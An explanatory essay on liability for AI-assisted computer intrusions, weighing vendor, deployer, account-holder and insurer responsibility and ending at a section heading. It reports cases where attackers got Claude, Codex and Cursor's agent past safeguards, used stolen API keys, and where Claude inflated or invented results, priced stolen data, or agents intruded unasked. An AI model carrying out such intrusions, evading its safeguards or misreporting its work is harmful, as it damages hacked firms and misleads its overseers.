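# Who pays when an AI assistant helps someone break into a computer system: model vendor, deployer or account holder

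## The parties, the recorded intrusions and a worked loss

Liability for AI-assisted intrusion concerns who bears the loss when someone uses a general-purpose AI assistant to break into a company's computers. An intrusion is access to a computer system without its owner's permission. Most countries treat it as a crime, and the intruder owes the victim compensation. Victims seldom recover much this way, because intruders tend to be anonymous or abroad and may have no money. The companies that supplied the assistant are easy to find and can often pay, as can some of the people whose accounts intruders use. A victim, or an insurer that has paid the victim, therefore has a reason to seek compensation from whoever supplied the tool.

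Makers of crowbars do not compensate burgled shops, but an AI assistant is a harder case because, unless the user has downloaded a copy, the model runs on a service that a company operates and charges for, under an account that the company can see and close. Current products can also act as agents that run commands, read the results and choose the next step, sometimes for hours without a person involved.

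### The chain from vendor to insurer

The model vendor trains an AI model and sells access to it. A deployer is a company that builds a product or service on a vendor's model and offers it to others. The account holder is the person or firm in whose name the assistant runs, and may or may not be the intruder. The hacked firm is the organisation whose systems the intruder enters. It bears the first loss, because it pays for the clean-up and loses sales before anyone has argued about fault. The hacked firm, the vendor and the deployer may each have insurers.

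Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent and now belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, Aurora, a ransomware group, ran Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet through Cursor's agent in attacks on 10 victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026. Ransomware groups lock or steal a company's data and demand payment for it. Anthropic was the model vendor, the maker of Cursor was the deployer, and the criminals were the users. A victim who wanted to sue would first have to work out which company was in a position to notice the attacks. A deployer knows its customers, while the vendor may see little more than the requests the deployer sends.

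One company is often both vendor and deployer. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code, a coding agent built on its own model, and OpenAI does the same with its coding agent, Codex. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hinton (2026), in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill*, reported a finding by the security firm Bitsight that capable criminals rent servers to run such models with the safety controls removed. These criminals have no account with the model's developer, which can neither watch the attack nor stop it.

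Misuse resistance is the set of measures that make a model hard to use for crime: refusals, filters, identity checks, monitoring and account bans. The vendor trains the model, so it controls how readily the model refuses. Identity checks are mainly the job of whoever signs up the customer, which in a product like Cursor is the deployer. Either the vendor or the deployer could do the monitoring. In each of the recorded intrusions, some of these measures failed, at least for a while.

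### Three kinds of account holder

Whether an account holder should pay anything depends on how the assistant came to be running in that person's name.

The simplest case is the intruder who opens an account, pays for it and types the requests. This person has committed a crime and is liable for the whole loss. The difficulty is recovering the money, because the name on the account may be false and a court order against someone in another country may be unenforceable.

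When a thief uses a stolen account or key to get the assistant's help, the company's records show the owner's name. If the owner was at fault, it was for leaving the key where a thief could find it. The owner may also be a solvent business with a known address, which makes it a more attractive target for a claim than the thief.

An ordinary user may ask for something lawful, and the agent may enter a system the user never meant to touch. That user had no criminal intent, and it is unclear what more a careful person would have done. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that some agents that major AI companies accidentally let loose have already broken into government websites without anyone asking them to.

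### The recorded intrusions

Public knowledge of intrusions that a user asked for comes mostly from vendors that monitor their own services and from intruders who are careless with the servers they use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected itself. Carelessness exposed three others. One intruder was working from somebody else's server, and the owner noticed, downloaded the intruder's files and passed them to the security researchers behind OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The Aurora group accidentally left a server unsecured, according to Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026). Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the third intruder by scanning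 the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. Reuters reported this in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), which Claims Journal also carried.

| Intruder | When | Model and tool | Organisations entered | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | Detected mid-September 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | "A handful" of roughly 30 targets | Anthropic |
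| Lone amateur | Took over the Claude installation in February 2026; report in June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code; GPT-5.2-Codex through Codex | At least 14 | OALABS |
| Aurora ransomware group | April and May 2026 | Claude Sonnet, through Cursor | 7, with 10 victims in another count | Meduza; Infosecurity Magazine |
| Chinese-speaking criminal | From 25 September 2026 | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code, through Cairn | Over 100, of more than 1,200 tried | Claims Journal |

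Both counts for Aurora trace back to the same research firm, Gambit Security. One may cover companies attacked and the other only companies broken into. More generally, the record depends on vendors noticing misuse and criminals being careless. It leaves out careful criminals whom no vendor caught, so the true numbers are probably higher.

In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the human operators of a group it calls GTG-1002 chose the targets and ran several copies of Claude Code at once. Claude scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Claude also exaggerated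 its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims.

Those approvals matter for liability because they leave no doubt whose crime it was. A person gave the go-ahead before the attack moved from looking to breaking in, and another approval came before the data left. Anthropic, the vendor, investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities, and later improved the filters that look for hacking. By then some intrusions had succeeded. All of this comes from Anthropic alone, which has an interest in looking vigilant and gave no figure for the campaign's cost.

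The evidence about the amateur is better because the agents kept full logs on the server, and the researchers got all of them, covering more than 1,000 sessions. According to Help Net Security's summary of the findings, *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the intruder mostly gave short, vague orders, and Claude supplied the expertise he seemed to lack. After each success, Claude wrote up how it had got in and estimated what the stolen data might sell for. Safeguards were triggered ten times across all the sessions, nine times in Claude and once in Codex, and he usually got past them. OALABS pointed out that both models were at least a generation old. The logs contain no proof that he ever made money.

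The intruder was careless, at one point asking Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it, and the researchers concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa. A hacked firm might well identify him but could probably recover very little from him. Help Net Security reported no ban or warning by either vendor. The researchers thought broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models.

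Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign in the October 2026 case used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which vendors price their models. That is about $50 per successful break-in, or roughly $4 for every site the agents tried. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours of automated probing.

A break-in that costs the hacker little may also cost the victim little. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters that it had no indication of access to sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a standalone site with product support pages. The engine maker Cummins was looking into a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier ran for it. If the hacker entered the supplier's system,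 the supplier is the hacked firm and Cummins is one of the businesses that might claim against it.

The same case has two complications for anyone who wants to sue the suppliers of the hacker's tools. The hacker seems to have mixed models from two vendors, so a claimant might struggle to prove which one was used against its own site. The hacker also used Cairn, whose author wrote that the program "was not designed for hacking attacks" and gave it away, so there is no customer relationship and perhaps no money to recover.

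Other cases are similar. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reported that one hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reported that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code while breaking into six organisations in late June 2026, including an Australian energy utility. Gambit Security documented both cases, and in September it reported that a series of attacks driven by AI agents had hit 25 companies and taken at least 600,000 credit card records.

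Few of these intruders seem to have needed the best model on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reviews operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Every hacking case in the review involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against it. The review covers only the misuse that one vendor detected on its own service.

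### When the key belongs to someone else

The amateur had stolen his copy of Claude Code from a software developer, who used it on a rented server to build websites. The amateur broke into that server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied the whole installation to another machine. OALABS could see the developer's harmless projects and the attacks in one continuous set of logs. The amateur's files also held other stolen Claude installations, so he probably did this regularly.

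Most thieves steal an API key, a long password that a program sends to the vendor with every request. The vendor charges each request to the account that owns the key, so a thief can use the model at the owner's expense. Customers leave keys in public code, in phone apps or on websites, and criminals search these places constantly. Other customers lose their keys while looking for cheap access. One group that Anthropic tracked offered low-priced access to Claude, but secretly connected its customers to a different model and installed software that stole their credentials.

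Anthropic says a stolen key gives a thief loot, because the key can be resold; compute, because the thief can run attacks at somebody else's expense; and cover, because the vendor's records attribute those attacks to the key's owner. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, used one stolen key for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe another company's systems and continue attacking a non-profit organisation they had already breached. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the attack traffic in with the owners' normal use. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one platform for managing political campaigns.

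The account holder's degree of fault varies widely in these cases. In several of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the thieves got a company's AI keys from its software suppliers, so the company may not have been careless. Another group attacked a business that sells AI services, took the keys it held for several vendors' models, and used them to continue attacking that business and to attack unrelated targets. The business was therefore a victim of the group and also the holder of accounts used in the later attacks. Anthropic stresses that the keys came from its customers' systems and never from its own, but this is the vendor's own account, and its liability could depend on whether it is correct.

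Bitsight found a hacking platform for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, sets a spending limit and tells the agent which systems to attack. Hinton, reporting the firm's findings, wrote that the owner of the stolen key pays for the usage. Sysdig, a security firm, estimated that a victim could face more than $46,000 a day in charges, and over $100,000 a day for the most expensive models. Some insurers have begun to set a lower cap on what they pay for such charges. The bill from one intruder's hacking may be far smaller, since Fagerland's hacker attacked more than 1,200 sites on about $5,000 of tokens. The largest bills seem more likely when a thief resells the key to many users.

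A stolen key therefore causes two losses. The key's owner gets an unexpected bill from the vendor, and the hacked firm suffers the damage from the break-in. The evidence the firm can most easily get from the vendor is the name on the account, which leads to the owner. Whether the owner must pay the vendor depends largely on their contract, to which the hacked firm is not a party. The owner's liability to the hacked firm is a separate question.

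### An invented loss of $4.0 million

The published cases are much better on how the intruders worked than on what the victims lost. The following example is invented.

An intruder subscribes for $200 a month to a coding product. The deployer that sells the product built it on a model from a separate vendor, and paid that vendor $1.2m last year for access. With the product's help the intruder breaks into a manufacturer's systems. The manufacturer loses $4.0m:

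| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Response and repair | $0.8m |
| Lost profit | $2.0m |
| Customer notification and claims | $1.2m |
| Total | $4.0m |

The manufacturer has a cyber insurance policy with a retention of $0.25m and a limit of $3m. The manufacturer pays the first $0.25m of a covered loss, and the insurer pays up to $3m of the rest.

Here the intruder is the account holder. If the intruder had instead stolen the subscription from a software developer, the manufacturer would have lost the same $4.0m, but the account would be in the name of the developer, who has a business and perhaps insurance.

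### How the loss can move

The manufacturer has no contract with the deployer or the vendor, so a claim against either would have to rest on tort, the general law of civil wrongs. The most likely claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care owed to the person harmed. The manufacturer would have to persuade a court that the vendor or deployer owed care to a company it had never dealt with, that this care included better resistance to misuse, and that the lack of such resistance caused the loss. The vendor would argue that the intruder's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that ends an earlier actor's legal responsibility for the harm.

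Courts are often reluctant to make strangers pay for pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. The manufacturer's $2.0m of lost profit is probably an example, though its lawyers might argue that wrecked data or machines count as damaged property. Pure economic loss could make up half the manufacturer's claim or more.

The manufacturer could also try a claim under strict liability, where a company pays for harm it caused whether or not it took care. The law applies a version of this to some dangerous products. Such claims often depend on showing a design defect, a flaw that makes the product unreasonably unsafe. Jurisdictions differ on how strict the test for a defect is and on whether a hosted AI model is a product at all. Legislators can change the result with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions,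 which might include monitoring accounts and reporting intrusions to the authorities.

Contracts move losses between companies that deal with each other. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. For example, a deployer might promise to cover any claim against the vendor that arises from what the deployer's customers do. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Caps often equal the previous year's fees, which is why the facts include the deployer's $1.2m. The manufacturer signed neither contract, but the terms affect it indirectly because they determine which of the two companies ends up paying if it wins.

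Most hacked firms get their first money from insurance. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as repairs and lost profit, and third-party cover pays for claims that others bring against the policyholder. The manufacturer's $1.2m item falls under both, since it includes the manufacturer's own cost of notifying customers and the customers' claims against it. Policies then narrow this cover with exclusions, which remove a kind of loss entirely, and sublimits, which cap it below the policy's full limit. Even if neither applied, the manufacturer's insurer would pay $3.0m and the manufacturer would keep $1.0m, made up of the $0.25m retention and the $0.75m beyond the limit.

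After paying a claim, an insurer can sue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. The manufacturer's insurer has $3.0m to recover and lawyers on hand, so it may pursue the vendor with more determination than the manufacturer would. But it takes over the manufacturer's claim as it stands, so the vendor can raise the same defences against it, namely the intruder's crime and the economic nature of the loss.

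## The case for blaming the intruder and shielding the toolmaker

Some executives and policy researchers think the manufacturer in that example should have no claim against the vendor or the deployer. The intruder picked the target and broke in knowing it was illegal. The vendor and the deployer sold the same product to everybody, and most of their customers use it lawfully.

At the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December 2026, a Google executive compared the question of who pays for AI-assisted attacks with whether computer makers should answer for crimes that people commit on their machines, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, takes a similar approach. It makes unauthorised access a crime but does not allow civil suits over the negligent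 design of hardware or software. That bar applies only to suits under the Act, so a hacked firm can still try a negligence claim under state law.

The comparison has the same gap as the one with crowbars, since the vendor of a hosted model can watch the account and close it. The best answer is that a vendor can see a request without knowing its purpose. An intruder who tells an agent to look for weaknesses in a network types much the same words as a tester hired by the network's owner, and the Aurora group got in by tricking the agent. But this defense is stronger for a single request than for a long series of them. The amateur's copy of Claude estimated what stolen data might sell for, which no honest tester needs to know.

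### The hacked firm's share

UPS's chief executive told the same conference that companies have their own duty to protect the data they hold. UPS holds 70 petabytes of it and would have to answer for a breach, according to 中财网's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), a Chinese summary of the discussion. The hacked firm decides what data to keep, how fast to repair known flaws and how much insurance to buy. An insurer can inspect those choices and set a price. A vendor knows nothing about a stranger's network and could hardly price the risk of a break-in there. (Supporters of vendor liability reply that the vendor can often prevent the loss more cheaply.)

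The UPS chief only partly sides with the vendors, however, because she also wanted AI companies to share responsibility for security costs in a way that would depend on the case. Sina Finance's news flash *卡夫亨氏首席执行官就人工智能发表看法* (2026) reports that Kraft Heinz's chief executive went further and said model developers should bear more of the responsibility. He was still unsure who should finally pay for an attack.

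Even a careful firm can be hacked. The UPS chief said that companies used to have about seven days to repair a flaw and that this is now far too long. The agents in the campaign that Fagerland uncovered typically needed less than a day. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that attackers "only have to win once", while defenders have to win every time.

Help is also scarce after a break-in. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reported that security companies cannot keep up with demand. A firm that cannot get help has less control over its loss than the argument assumes. Still, the vendor did not cause the shortage, and a firm that prepared in advance will do better.

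### Defenders and refusals

Defenders need models that can find weaknesses, just as attackers do. *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a joint effort to use AI to protect critical public services. Several of those companies sell such models and so have a commercial reason to stress the defensive uses, but those uses are real. At Reuters NEXT, Google's head of infrastructure said that AI can find and repair software flaws faster than before and can prove mathematically that some software is secure. The search company Perplexity said it had used AI-based security tools to repel an autonomous AI attacker.

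Open-ended liability could make vendors refuse security work. If the deployer in the invented example had to cover the whole $4.0m, one intrusion would cost it a year's revenue from about 1,667 subscriptions at $200 a month. The deployer earns the same fee from a security tester as from someone building a recipe website, but the tester's requests look far more like an intruder's. The cheapest way to limit the risk is to refuse anything that resembles hacking. Defenders would then lose a tool, while determined intruders would switch to other models, as the researchers who recovered the amateur's logs feared.

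The calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because under a negligence rule the deployer would pay only for intrusions that its own carelessness had allowed. But no court has settled how much care a vendor or deployer owes in these cases, and until one does, a nervous legal department may treat every doubtful request as a possible lawsuit.

Vendors can also check who is asking, instead of serving everybody or refusing everybody. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, it called the model "strikingly capable" at hacking and released it only to a small group of trusted organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to secure critical software. Large companies pass such checks easily, but a two-person security firm or a volunteer who maintains free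 software may not, so some defenders could still be left without access.

### Ball's bargain

The most developed plan for a shield comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at the policy organisation Fathom and at the Mercatus Center. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a trade. Vendors would submit to outside inspection and in return would get a safe harbour from tort claims over what their users do. It would work as follows:

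1. A legislature sets up a government commission, which licenses private governance bodies. Each body has to show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
2. A vendor chooses whether to join and, if so, which body to apply to.
3. The body checks the vendor against its published safety and security standards, certifies the vendor if it passes, and audits it once a year.
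4. Certification protects the vendor from all tort liability for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
5. The vendor loses the protection if its conduct is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can also withdraw it if the vendor stops meeting the standards.
6. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent. Every vendor which that body certified then loses its protection.

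The last step is meant to stop vendors from choosing the most lenient inspector. If one vendor's badly supervised model causes a disaster, its competitors under the same inspector lose their liability shield too, so every vendor has a reason to avoid a lax inspector.

Because of the word "grossly" in step 5, a certified vendor that was merely careless, for example by taking too long to notice a suspicious account, would owe the hacked firm nothing under Ball's plan. The annual audit is supposed to catch such carelessness. Ball's list of useful safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. But each private body would write its own standards, so the plan does not guarantee any particular level of misuse resistance.

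The safe harbour covers only misuse by others. If a vendor runs a model internally and the model escapes and harms strangers, the vendor stays liable. Consumer protection, civil rights and other statutes would also still apply. An agent that breaks into a system when its user asked for something lawful fits poorly into either category, misuse by others or use by the vendor, because the user did not misuse it and the vendor was not using it.

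Ball also offers weaker versions of the safe harbour. It could cover only incidents below some threshold, such as $500m of property damage. Above that, the vendor could get either no protection or a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court assumes the vendor took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. A legislature could also replace the safe harbour entirely with such a presumption. The manufacturer could then sue over its $4.0m, but it would need evidence about the vendor's internal practices from the start. Ball expects some vendors would not bother to join for this weaker protection.

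### Why Ball distrusts tort law here

Ball accepts that tort law works reasonably well for most harms, including many that people will cause with AI. But Ball objects to using it against the makers of "platform technologies", on which almost everything else runs. A person cheated over the telephone cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody expects it to pay for what a customer does with the electricity.

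Negligence law often asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball thinks this test doesn't work for a company that sells machine intelligence, because people use intelligence for everything, so every harm is foreseeable in some sense. Ball imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. If the seller had to pay for everything anyone did with intelligence afterwards, nobody would stay in that business for long.

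The example counts against a rule that makes vendors pay for every misuse. It is less persuasive about break-ins with a coding agent, because vendors already test for, monitor and report on that specific danger. A court could ask whether a vendor took sensible precautions against hacking without holding it responsible for human thought in general.

The telephone comparison also has limits. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) explains that a phone company is a carrier, which passes on whatever callers say without knowing their words or being responsible for them. A newspaper chooses its words and is liable for them. In June 2026 a German court treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own statements, making Google's position more like a newspaper's. The case concerned false information, so it settles little about hacking. But an AI model that writes the code for a break-in contributes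 something a telephone line never does. Ball also acknowledges that phone and electricity companies are among the most heavily regulated in America, which is why the plan pairs the shield with inspections.

The remaining objections concern how courts work. Claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup sold mainly to Western customers, using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If somebody had caused harm with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the harm. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts would produce few precedents, and judges and juries without expertise would set the early standards from whatever cases reached them. Ball also fears that negligence would become strict liability for open-weight models, because a claimant could always point to a precaution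 that only a hosted model allows.

Ball still argues that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the cost of AI-assisted crime. If criminals used agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, Ball writes, leaving police and taxpayers to deal with them all would be "fundamentally unjust". Under the plan, developers would bear their part through precautions and inspections, before anyone is hurt.

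### The bills

Legislators have proposed several versions of this trade. In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, which resembled Ball's plan. Private bodies would have certified AI developers, and an early draft gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom backed the bill, which did not pass that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers that publish documentation about their models, but only when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the product to serve a client, so it would not cover a break-in.

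Illinois's SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham sponsored in 2026, came closer to a general shield. A developer of a frontier model would escape liability for "critical harms" if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Critical harms meant disasters such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of property damage, so the manufacturer's $4.0m loss would be far too small to qualify. Ball's threshold version instead protects vendors in small cases and exposes them in very large ones.

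*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Congress was still drafting bills, while the White House wanted to keep AI safe through lawsuits, without new rules. That position fits badly with a shield for vendors. If lawsuits are the main thing that keeps vendors careful, a law that blocks those lawsuits needs to replace them with another safeguard, such as Ball's inspections.

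### When the intruder cannot pay

The view is weakest on compensation. The intruder seldom has $4.0m, so a shield leaves the loss with the manufacturer and its insurer. The insurer would gain nothing from subrogation against a certified vendor, so it would have to recover the money through premiums. Companies that buy cyber insurance, including those that have never used an AI assistant, would then pay for most of the damage.

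Supporters of the shield can reply that society already treats burglary this way. If the burglar has no money, the shop claims on its insurance, and nobody looks for another company in the chain that could pay. Supporters can add that lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate victims. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. On that figure, a $4.0m award against the vendor would leave the manufacturer and its insurer with about $2.0m between them, probably after years in court. Ball's main answer is that inspections should prevent many of the intrusions.

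The point about waste is good, but it supports a different reform at least as well. Ball contrasts the courts with the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which delivers an estimated 85 per cent of its money to victims. That programme shields vaccine makers from most lawsuits, but it also uses a tax on each dose to pay people injured by vaccines. Ball's plan would shield vendors without creating a fund for victims. Vendors could pay into a similar fund for hacked firms, though somebody would have to decide which intrusions qualified, and firms with poor security might rely on it.

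A shield for vendors alone would also shift some claims to deployers. Ball expects tort law to remain useful where companies deploy AI, and a deployer that merely resells access to a certified vendor's model might have no certificate of its own. The manufacturer would then sue the deployer, which may be much smaller than the vendor and less able to pay.

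## The case for making the model vendor pay

A shield for the model vendor leaves the manufacturer with a claim against the deployer, or against nobody. Some lawyers and politicians think the vendor should bear the loss instead. They argue that the vendor can prevent more intrusions than anyone else at a lower cost, knows the most about how criminals use its models, earns money from the access that intruders buy, and can pay when the intruder can't. The idea has support even in an administration that is wary of AI regulation. Uren (2026) reports in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* that on 15 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate", and criticised them for requesting liability shields.

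### The cheapest cost avoider

The argument about prevention goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. Preventing every accident would cost more than the accidents themselves. He proposed putting the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have avoided it at the least expense. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to skip the others.

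In the campaign that Fagerland uncovered, AI agents tried to enter more than 1,200 sites. Preventing the break-ins at the victims' end would have meant checking all of those sites and repairing the weak ones. A vendor that recognised the pattern could have protected them all at once by closing the account, and it could use the same filter against the next campaign. But the hacker seems to have used models from two vendors, so closing one account might only have slowed the attack, while a repaired site is also safer from other intruders. The vendor seems to be the party that can most cheaply prevent attacks that rely on an agent's speed, but the firm is that party when an attack exploits a flaw it has known about for a year.

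Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They would have courts ask which party is better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. A court doesn't have to work out the right precaution itself. A vendor knows what its filters cost, how often they fail and how often they block honest customers. It knows much less about what a break-in costs a stranger, as supporters of a shield point out, but it would soon learn from hacked firms' claims.

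Sometimes nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is. For such cases, Calabresi advised putting the loss on the party that can most easily pay or persuade others to take precautions. This is probably the best argument for choosing the vendor, because it can write security requirements into its contracts with deployers and charge riskier customers more. The manufacturer has no contract with the vendor or the deployer, so it can't pay them to take precautions.

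The argument that vendors should pay because they profit rests on how access is priced. If a vendor bears none of the damage, the price of access leaves it out, and customers buy more of the risky service than they would if the price included it. Profit alone is a weak reason to hold a vendor liable, since phone companies also earn money from fraudsters' calls.

### The judgment-proof problem

The intruder could have prevented the whole loss at no expense by not breaking in. But the threat of damages only influences people who expect to pay them. Someone who owns $10,000 has no more to lose from a $4.0m judgment than from a $10,000 one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, shows that such people take too little care, do too much of the risky activity and have little reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly cover sums they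 could not have paid anyway.

Prison is supposed to deter people who can't pay damages, but an anonymous intruder abroad may escape prison too. To give anyone a financial reason to prevent the intrusion, the law has to make someone other than the intruder liable.

Small deployers can be judgment-proof as well, and the effect depends on the liability rule. Suppose that monitoring costs a deployer $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $4.0m intrusion from 10 to 5 per cent. It prevents $200,000 of expected loss a year, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the deployer's total assets are $1.5m:

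- Under strict liability, the deployer expects to pay $150,000 a year without monitoring and $75,000 with it. Monitoring saves it only $75,000, so it doesn't buy.
- Under a negligence rule that treats monitoring as reasonable care, a deployer that monitors owes nothing. Monitoring saves it $150,000, so it buys.

A deployer with $0.5m would not buy the monitoring under either strict liability or negligence. Shavell's general result is that negligence still works for defendants who are too poor for strict liability to work properly. A large vendor that could pay the full $4.0m would buy the monitoring under both rules, which is a reason to bring the claim against the vendor.

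### Negligence or strict liability

Supporters of vendor liability disagree about what a victim should have to prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under existing law. The victim would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

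Negligence law can cover an ordinary intrusion by a user, provided the court does not treat the crime as a superseding cause. But standards of care for AI are still forming. A jury might well find that Anthropic responded carefully to the espionage campaign. A claimant would have more evidence of carelessness in the amateur's logs, because he usually got past the safeguards.

Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether the vendor had been careful. The vendor would have a reason to consider every precaution, including ones that no outsider would think to raise in court, and to ask whether a risky product should be on sale at all. Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a negligence rule makes people careful, but careful people still pay nothing for the harm they cause, so they may do too much of the activity.

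A hacked firm that expects full compensation from the model vendor has less reason to repair its systems. Courts could deal with this by reducing the award when the firm was careless.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, explains strict liability with the example of a tiger, whose owner must pay if it hurts someone, however good the cage. The comparison suits an AI agent that breaks into a system unasked. It fits less well in an ordinary intrusion, where a person deliberately uses the assistant to attack the victim.

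### Abnormally dangerous activity

American courts already apply strict liability to some activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them. Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, wants courts to treat advanced AI the same way. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares it with blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. Vendors themselves say models are getting better at exploiting security flaws, and guardrails will always be imperfect. Porcaro concludes that some of the risk remains whatever the vendor does.

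Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole loss from either. This would cover intrusions by users, and the manufacturer could claim the full $4.0m from the host instead of pursuing the penniless intruder.

Existing doctrine fits poorly, however. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, whereas the manufacturer lost money and data. A hacked hospital or water plant would be a better test case. The other obstacle is that the danger in an ordinary intrusion comes from the user's crime. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corporation* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to treat the marketing of handguns as ultrahazardous because the injuries came from what other people did with the guns. A vendor would cite that reasoning. Tort law is mostly state law, so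 a state legislature could settle the matter by statute, as Porcaro notes.

### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is concerned with much larger disasters. If an AI system killed millions of people, no company could pay the damages, and there might be no court left to award them. Ordinary liability therefore gives a vendor too little reason to prevent such an event. This is Shavell's problem on a scale where even the richest company is judgment-proof. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. The vendor would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened.

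For example, suppose that one in 1,000 accidents of some type would turn into a disaster costing $500bn that nobody could compensate. Courts would then award about $500m in punitive damages for each of the smaller accidents. Weil would allow such awards without proof of malice or recklessness, which US law normally requires. He also favours strict liability for dangerous AI systems and compulsory liability insurance.

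This proposal only partly covers ordinary intrusions. The manufacturer would have to win its $4.0m under some other rule, then show that the same failure could have led to something far worse, such as an attack on a power grid. Most break-ins into a company's website wouldn't qualify. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would be $36m here. It allows courts to count harm the claimant might have suffered, but most of the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on other people.

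### Dividing the bill

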